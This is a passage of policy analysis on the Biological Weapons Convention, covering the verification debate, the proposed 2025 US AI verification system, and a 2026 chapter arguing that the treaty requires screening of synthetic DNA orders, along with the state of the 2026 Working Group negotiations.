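He also argued that without a central body nobody could dismiss biological weapons as "someone else's problem". This is the least convincing part of the chapter, because by his own account many members of the network spend most of their time and money on other things. A health ministry has its own reasons to want safe laboratories, so shared ownership may work well for laboratory safety. But it has no reason to ask another government an awkward question about a laboratory, and the unread confidence-building returns suggest that hardly anyone does this kind of checking when it is open to everyone.

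The two models are also compatible. The chapter makes a good case that biology requires working with scientists, whatever else states do. It does not show that an inspectorate would prevent that work, and Millett's remark about adding a technical solution later implies that it would not.

### The case for binding verification

VERTIC, a London group that studies how treaties are monitored, defended verification in the 2011 debate by pointing out that no verification system offers certainty, yet few people call nuclear inspections useless. It argued that regular checks may deter a state even when the chance of detection is below five per cent. It did not cite a biological case for that figure, but the reasoning is sound, because a government that must file declarations, admit visitors and explain discrepancies has more to hide and more chances to make a mistake. Revill adds that satellite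 images, open-source research and the forensic study of microbes have all improved since VEREX. He argues that using several methods together could raise confidence even if none is decisive.

Defenders also cite Iraq. Johannes Rath, drawing on the UN inspectors' experience there, wrote that Iraq did no new research or development on biological weapons while they were at work. Kosal replied that sanctions, no-fly zones and the threat of invasion were also in effect, so nobody can credit the inspectors alone. She added that their findings left enough doubt to feed the case for war in 2003. The Security Council had required Iraq to declare all its activities, which in effect asked inspectors to prove that nothing else existed. Rath thought the doubt this left was a reason for a future system to check what states declare instead.

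Opponents answer that a clean inspection could create false confidence, and that honest states would bear most of the burden. Jeremy Littlewood, a Canadian policy analyst, makes a similar argument about the burden in *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024), a UNIDIR collection of four expert views. Allegations of offensive work have concerned fewer than a tenth of states parties, so he would keep routine checks light and save intrusive ones for serious suspicion. He would also give priority to establishing whether anyone has used a biological weapon. Anastasia Malygina, of St Petersburg State University, wants mandatory and impartial rules for all states. They would file declarations in the first year, inspections of certain facilities would follow, and both would expand after five years. Littlewood's plan would cost less, but somebody would have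 to decide which states deserve suspicion, which is among the questions on which states parties agree least.

The cost of verification is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In 2023 the treaty's meetings and staff cost about $2.1 million. That year the chemical weapons inspectorate spent about $32 million on verification, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, spent about $164 million. The protocol's $30 million would be about $53 million today. That would be a large increase for the BWC but a small sum for governments that wanted verification.

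### Confidence without proof

Much of the dispute is about what people expect verification to do. Shearer, Potter and colleagues on the Johns Hopkins team tried to avoid this dispute in an earlier study, *BWC Assurance*, by asking about "assurance", meaning the degree of certainty that states are keeping their obligations. They held 36 interviews between August 2020 and July 2021, 16 with people who worked on or with national delegations and 20 with independent experts, including Millett. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2023. The interviews were again unattributed, and the researchers did not design the study to measure how common each opinion was.

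The interviewees disagreed more about "verification" than about any other term. Some took it to mean concrete evidence that a country was doing nothing forbidden, which they thought impossible in biology. Others wanted greater transparency and would accept some doubt. Two diplomats could therefore disagree about whether verification was feasible while agreeing about what inspectors could find out. One interviewee from a delegation thought that some governments used the ambiguity as a smokescreen.

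Most interviewees supported the idea of assurance, and many preferred a package of measures to any single one. Several said gradual steps were better than stalemate, including some whose real aim was a binding protocol. Suggestions included analysing the confidence-building returns, routinely using formal consultations so that a request no longer sounded like an accusation, and arranging voluntary visits between countries. One delegation objected that visits give only a false sense of assurance when the host controls what visitors see. The same objection applies to much of Millett's network, which depends on what its members choose to share.

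Multiple interviewees thought the main barriers were political. This fits the record of 2001, but political and technical barriers are hard to separate, because uncertain evidence gives governments more room to interpret it as they please. In the UNIDIR collection, Shearer wrote that nobody can check all the biology in a country, so a protocol should set concrete standards for laws, oversight and reporting, and inspectors should verify that states meet them. This would bring binding rules to the work Millett valued, but a state determined to cheat could still meet every standard. The International Science Council (2025) has suggested judging compliance on a scale, partly because some countries fall short for lack of capacity.

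### The American proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead enforcement of the treaty worldwide, using a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid-19 pandemic and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The passage took less than two minutes, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The White House published no plan, so nobody outside the administration could say what the system would examine, who would run it or whether states would have to admit inspectors.

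The speech was still a change for the government that had ended the protocol talks. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and NTI welcomed the attention and suggested that AI could detect signs of illicit work. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to treat the remark as a political opportunity and worry less about its technical content. He warned that the opportunity was already slipping away, since nothing had followed by early December.

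The administration explained its position on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event beside the treaty's one-day annual meeting in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI might help governments with their confidence-building returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, help trace their source, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He said it could also "possibly support eventual verification measures". His last paragraph, on verification itself, called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper.

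Most of DiNanno's list would suit Millett's network better than an inspectorate, because it would help willing governments do what they have already promised. AI could also read and compare thousands of returns, which nobody now does. But however good the software becomes, verification also requires someone to obtain information from places a government would rather keep closed, and other governments to accept the conclusions. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the first of these points, arguing that the proposal cannot create a regime that states have not agreed to. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) would leave the final judgement on compliance to people and have states develop common standards for the tools.

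In December 2026, more than fourteen months after Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told states parties in Geneva that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance. The Brussels Times reported his remarks in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

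## What has Millett said since leaving about the treaty's limits and how to strengthen it?

Millett left the UN in 2014 and has since worked mainly with biologists and the companies that supply them. He held a fellowship at the Wilson Center in Washington, consulted for the World Health Organization (WHO), and was a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He was vice president for responsibility at the iGEM Foundation, which runs the student competition, when NTI named him founding executive director of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS is based in Geneva and works on norms and tools for safe bioscience.

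His views on the treaty in these years are hard to separate from other people's. His chapter on science reviews for Whitby and colleagues came out in 2015, but it covered the past work of his old office. He took part in the Johns Hopkins interviews, but the remarks in them were unattributed. When NTI announced his appointment, he spoke of filling "critical biosecurity gaps" with industry and governments, and did not mention the treaty.

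The fullest recent statement on the treaty under Millett's name is *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, a 2026 book chapter he co-wrote with Tessa Alexanian, who works with him at IBBIS, Ayelet Berman, who works at a health security centre in Singapore, and Isaac Heron, who is in Oxford's economics department. They argue that the treaty already covers DNA made to order, and that governments should have sellers check what each customer is buying and who the customer is. The chapter is good evidence of the views Millett was willing to put his name to, but it doesn't identify which parts are his.

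### From Article I to a check on orders

Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA, the molecules that carry genetic instructions. A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. The service has become much cheaper, and most of what it produces is harmless. But scientists can build some viruses from their genetic sequence alone, and older controls mostly cover physical stocks of dangerous microbes. The United States warned other states parties in 2018 that these controls might no longer be enough.

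Alexanian and colleagues begin with the treaty's wording. Article I covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the treaty's aim, stated in the preamble, is to "exclude completely" their use as weapons. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, a treaty's words are read in their ordinary sense and in light of its purpose. A virus assembled from purchased DNA is still a biological agent, and an exception for it would defeat the treaty's purpose.

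They then argue that states must read the treaty in light of new science. Article XII requires reviews of the treaty to take new science into account, and the Seventh Review Conference declared that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. (The chapter at one point dates that conference to 2014, but it met in December 2011.) Broad terms in a treaty can also cover later technology, and international law generally applies to new technologies unless a treaty excludes them. The International Court of Justice relied on a similar principle in 1996, when it held that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons as it does to other weapons. This part of the argument is convincing. The ISU's list of past agreements, compiled for the 2022 Review Conference, already included agents "artificially created or altered".

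Article III of the treaty bans transfers, and Article IV requires governments to take "any necessary measures" to prevent violations. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires all UN members to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, including through border and export controls. Alexanian and colleagues reason that if agents made from synthetic DNA fall under the treaty, these controls should cover synthetic DNA too.

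But Article X protects peaceful exchange, so governments cannot restrict everything. Nor can they sort orders by purpose, the test in Article I, because a buyer with a hostile purpose is unlikely to admit it. The chapter's answer is synthesis screening, in which a company compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and checks the customer's identity. Most orders go straight through. Under an industry standard from March 2024, staff should follow up on the few that are flagged by getting a written account of the intended use, confirming that the customer has suitable safety controls, and looking into the customer's institution or research record. They will usually find a legitimate purpose and fill the order. They may refuse if, for example, the customer wants large pieces of the smallpox genome or is under UN sanctions.

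Alexanian and colleagues argue that without a procedure like this, a government must either let every order through, which neglects Article IV, or treat every order as suspect, which neglects Article X.

The chapter also answers a legal objection. On a narrow reading of Article I, material with even a slight peaceful justification is not a weapon, and states should promote access to it instead of controlling it. The chapter replies that states do not follow this reading in practice. States already weigh the benefits of risky research against the chance of accident or misuse and regulate it accordingly, and state practice counts when lawyers interpret a treaty.

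### Three recommendations that need no new treaty

The first recommendation is that the next Review Conference adopt a statement on screening. Alexanian and colleagues propose wording that calls on states parties to adopt laws or other measures so that those who make or transfer potentially dangerous synthetic nucleic acids screen orders, and to avoid restricting peaceful transfers. Delegates could put the statement in the Final Declaration under Articles IV and X, as they have done with agreements on laboratory safety, education and disease surveillance. The statement would be politically binding and would not need ratification. If the conference produces no Final Declaration, the text could introduce the next programme of meetings instead.

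They also want governments, companies, scientists and non-governmental organisations to use the treaty's meetings to work out good screening practice. When states parties set the work programme at a Review Conference, they could give screening a year of its own, divide it among existing themes, create a working group for it, or assign it to a new standing body on science or cooperation.

The third recommendation is for each country to apply the same rules to sales at home as to exports. At a minimum, states would agree that both need control, and they could go further by copying the genetic terms of their export lists into their domestic ones. Alexanian and colleagues think it would be best for states to begin controlling sequences by what they do, such as making an organism more harmful, and not only by the organism they come from. They propose that each government change its own rules and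 compare experiences with others in Geneva, rather than follow a model law.

This is close to the networked approach Millett described in 2011, in which companies and scientists share the work with governments, but it relies more on law. Much of Millett's earlier outreach used codes of conduct and persuasion, whereas the chapter concludes that states "should require screening".

### Does a general duty require this particular measure?

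Article IV requires governments to take necessary measures but does not specify which ones. One country might license the laboratories that may buy certain sequences, another might license the sellers, and a third with no synthesis companies might concentrate on imports. Alexanian and colleagues show that screening is a sensible way to meet the duty, and that a country with a large synthesis industry would struggle to meet it without some way of sorting orders. But they do not show that Article IV requires every state party to adopt screening.

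Their wording on this point varies. In the summary of recommendations, they ask states to agree that screening is "consistent with" their obligations, which would only confirm that states may screen. In the draft text for the Review Conference, they call on states to screen. A government that dislikes the idea could accept the first wording and reject the second.

The chapter's survey of national laws gives the argument mixed support. Export controls are the best evidence for it. Every country that the authors knew to have synthesis companies, including China, India, Japan, South Africa, the United States and the members of the European Union, has nucleic acids on its export list. About 40 per cent of UN members have export lists for biological materials, but the authors did not check every list for nucleic acids.

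Domestic rules have many more gaps. The domestic lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea do not explicitly include synthetic nucleic acids. In Canada, Germany, Singapore, Switzerland and several other countries, the law seems broad enough to cover them, but the lists leave them out. A company in Tokyo may therefore need an export licence to send a listed viral gene to Seoul, but Japan's domestic list does not explicitly cover the same gene when the buyer is in Osaka.

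Denmark, France, Hungary, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States do have domestic controls, but their scope varies. The American list covers viral sequences only if they can produce infectious virus by themselves, whereas France also regulates sequences of more than 800 base pairs (the unit of DNA length) from listed viruses.

Listing a sequence also doesn't tell companies how to screen for it, and most governments had issued no guidance on screening when the main text was written in 2024. The United States had issued guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. A later American framework directed researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, which also affects foreign suppliers. Britain published guidance in October 2024. A postscript covering events up to January 2026 adds a New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory, draft European Union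 rules, and a 2025 American executive order that calls for a new framework.

The trend supports the chapter's recommendations more than its legal claim. The parties' practice helps to settle what a treaty means when it shows that they agree, but most parties to this treaty have not acted. Alexanian and colleagues use existing controls as evidence of what the treaty means and missing controls as evidence that governments should do more. Both points can be true, but the missing controls weaken the argument about the treaty's meaning.

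The record of the treaty's own meetings is similar. States parties have discussed screening since 2009, and Britain told the 2011 Review Conference that it was relevant to Article IV. In 2012 the states parties agreed by consensus to support beneficial uses of gene synthesis and keep its use peaceful, but they did not mention screening. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes 127 of the treaty's parties, a clear majority, wrote that synthetic biology needed regulation, provided this did not hamper development. Germany described the industry's screening codes in 2011 but thought its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter weapon-makers. In 2015 Iran warned that new science must not become a pretext for trade limits. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that most states already agree and that the next Review Conference need only put this in writing. States do broadly agree that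 the treaty covers synthetic biology, but the paper's evidence on screening itself comes mostly from a handful of mainly Western governments.

### What screening cannot catch

Most lists name organisms, but a harmful sequence may not closely resemble anything on them. In 2023, Millett and eight colleagues published an article on the weaknesses of such lists. According to the chapter, a system based on function might also be harder to evade with the help of AI, though building one would be technically demanding.

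Screening also has gaps in coverage. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group with a screening protocol, has 34 members in nine countries, and not all of them are synthesis companies. Nobody knows how many firms follow a rival code from 2009. A 2022 WHO guidance document describes a hypothetical case in which someone orders from a company outside the consortium, which fails to screen, and uses the material to make a hybrid virus. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines to make DNA themselves, which is why the New Zealand bill and the European draft include rules for these machines.

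Screening also does nothing about dangerous microbes that people take from nature or from an existing collection. It is weakest against governments, because a state weapons programme could order DNA through a respectable institute or make its own, and the officials enforcing the screening law would answer to the same government. Screening could make an attack harder for individuals and small groups, which is a good reason to adopt it. But it would not show whether a government was complying with the treaty, and the chapter doesn't propose a way to do that. The chapter also gives no figures on how often screening has stopped or missed a dangerous order.

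IBBIS has a stake in the outcome. It offers the Common Mechanism, one of six screening tools that the chapter lists, and is developing others for checking customers. The Common Mechanism is free, so the interest is not mainly commercial. But Alexanian and colleagues write that IBBIS intends to be a home for international work on screening practice, and their second recommendation would create official demand for such work. They disclose their affiliations, and people who build screening tools know the subject well. States parties would still want advice from experts with no tool of their own before endorsing a standard.

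### What the Working Group could do with these ideas

All three recommendations depend on agreement among states parties. The Ninth Review Conference, held from 28 November to 16 December 2022, came close to failing. It dropped the usual article-by-article review because delegations could not agree on how to reflect recent accusations of weapons research, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. Delegates instead adopted a plan for future work and created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The group's mandate includes "possible legally binding measures". In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) count Russia's 2022 accusations against the United States and Ukraine among the events that put verification back on the agenda.

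The Working Group has seven topics: peaceful cooperation under Article X, developments in science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for a state that has been attacked, and the treaty's organisation and finances. Screening could come up under at least three of them.

In December 2025 the group missed its first target for a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). Delegates added a session in February 2026, using days taken from the session planned for August. By the end of the August session, the ISU calculated that they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, at least informally. The figure overstates their progress, because agreement on any passage is provisional until delegates accept the whole text, and some of the hardest passages were still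 in dispute.

The proposed mechanism to review science and technology is the part most useful for screening. Experts would take part as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. A review group would report to states parties every year and give each Review Conference a compilation covering the previous five years. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. CBW Events reported that delegates settled the reporting schedule and the temporary groups in August. They had not settled what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest, which would matter if developers of screening tools sat on a panel about screening.

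Such a body would fit the last of the chapter's options for a forum and help fill the gap in science reviews that Millett described in 2015. Regular reports from independent experts would reduce the need for each government to supply its own, although diplomats would still have to decide what the findings meant for the treaty.

The dispute over transfer controls is a bigger obstacle to the chapter's proposals. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals and object to what they call unilateral coercive measures, mainly economic and trade sanctions. CBW Events described this as probably the hardest issue before the group. On the last day in August, delegates agreed on a paragraph on transfer restrictions, based on language from earlier Review Conferences, but left one of its two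 sub-paragraphs open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still listed transfer controls among the deeply contested subjects in September.

Screening is part of this dispute because a company that refuses an order is refusing a transfer. Alexanian and colleagues include national sanctions among the proper grounds for refusal. To a government under such sanctions, a refusal on those grounds would look like the practice it has opposed in Geneva for years, now applied by a private company. The draft wording about avoiding restrictions on peaceful transfers would help only a little because, according to *BWC Article X* (2025), each state party decides for itself what that article requires. A way to appeal a refusal, or a published record of why companies turn customers down, might reassure importing countries more, but the chapter proposes neither.

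Greg Koblentz, an American biosecurity scholar, favours acting without waiting for consensus. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *A Plan B to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2022) summarises an article he co-wrote. The article found the treaty's scope still broad enough for new biotechnology but its updating mechanisms "no longer fit for purpose", and proposed that smaller groups of countries act together. Export controls suggest that this can work. Most of the exporting countries in Alexanian and colleagues' survey define controlled nucleic acids in identical words, and some governments coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, an informal club of exporters. Rules from a small group can spread faster than rules that need 189 states to agree, but countries outside the group are likely to see them as another restriction imposed by others.

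The Working Group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged delegates to agree on their report that week so that the Tenth Review Conference could act on it in 2027. In the speech, which The Brussels Times also reported, he noted that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no dedicated mechanism for cooperation. The draft report would create both. Delegates have shaped the two decisions to mirror each other, so the science mechanism, which could take up screening, is unlikely to go ahead without a deal on cooperation.

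An annual meeting of states parties, planned for 14 to 16 December, was to set the dates of the Review Conference. The Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, had suggested in August that delegates look for decisions the conference could put into effect at once, because anything that needed another round of approval might wait until the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A Review Conference can adopt a statement on screening without the group's report, but every delegation present would have to consent, including those that see export refusals as a breach of Article X.
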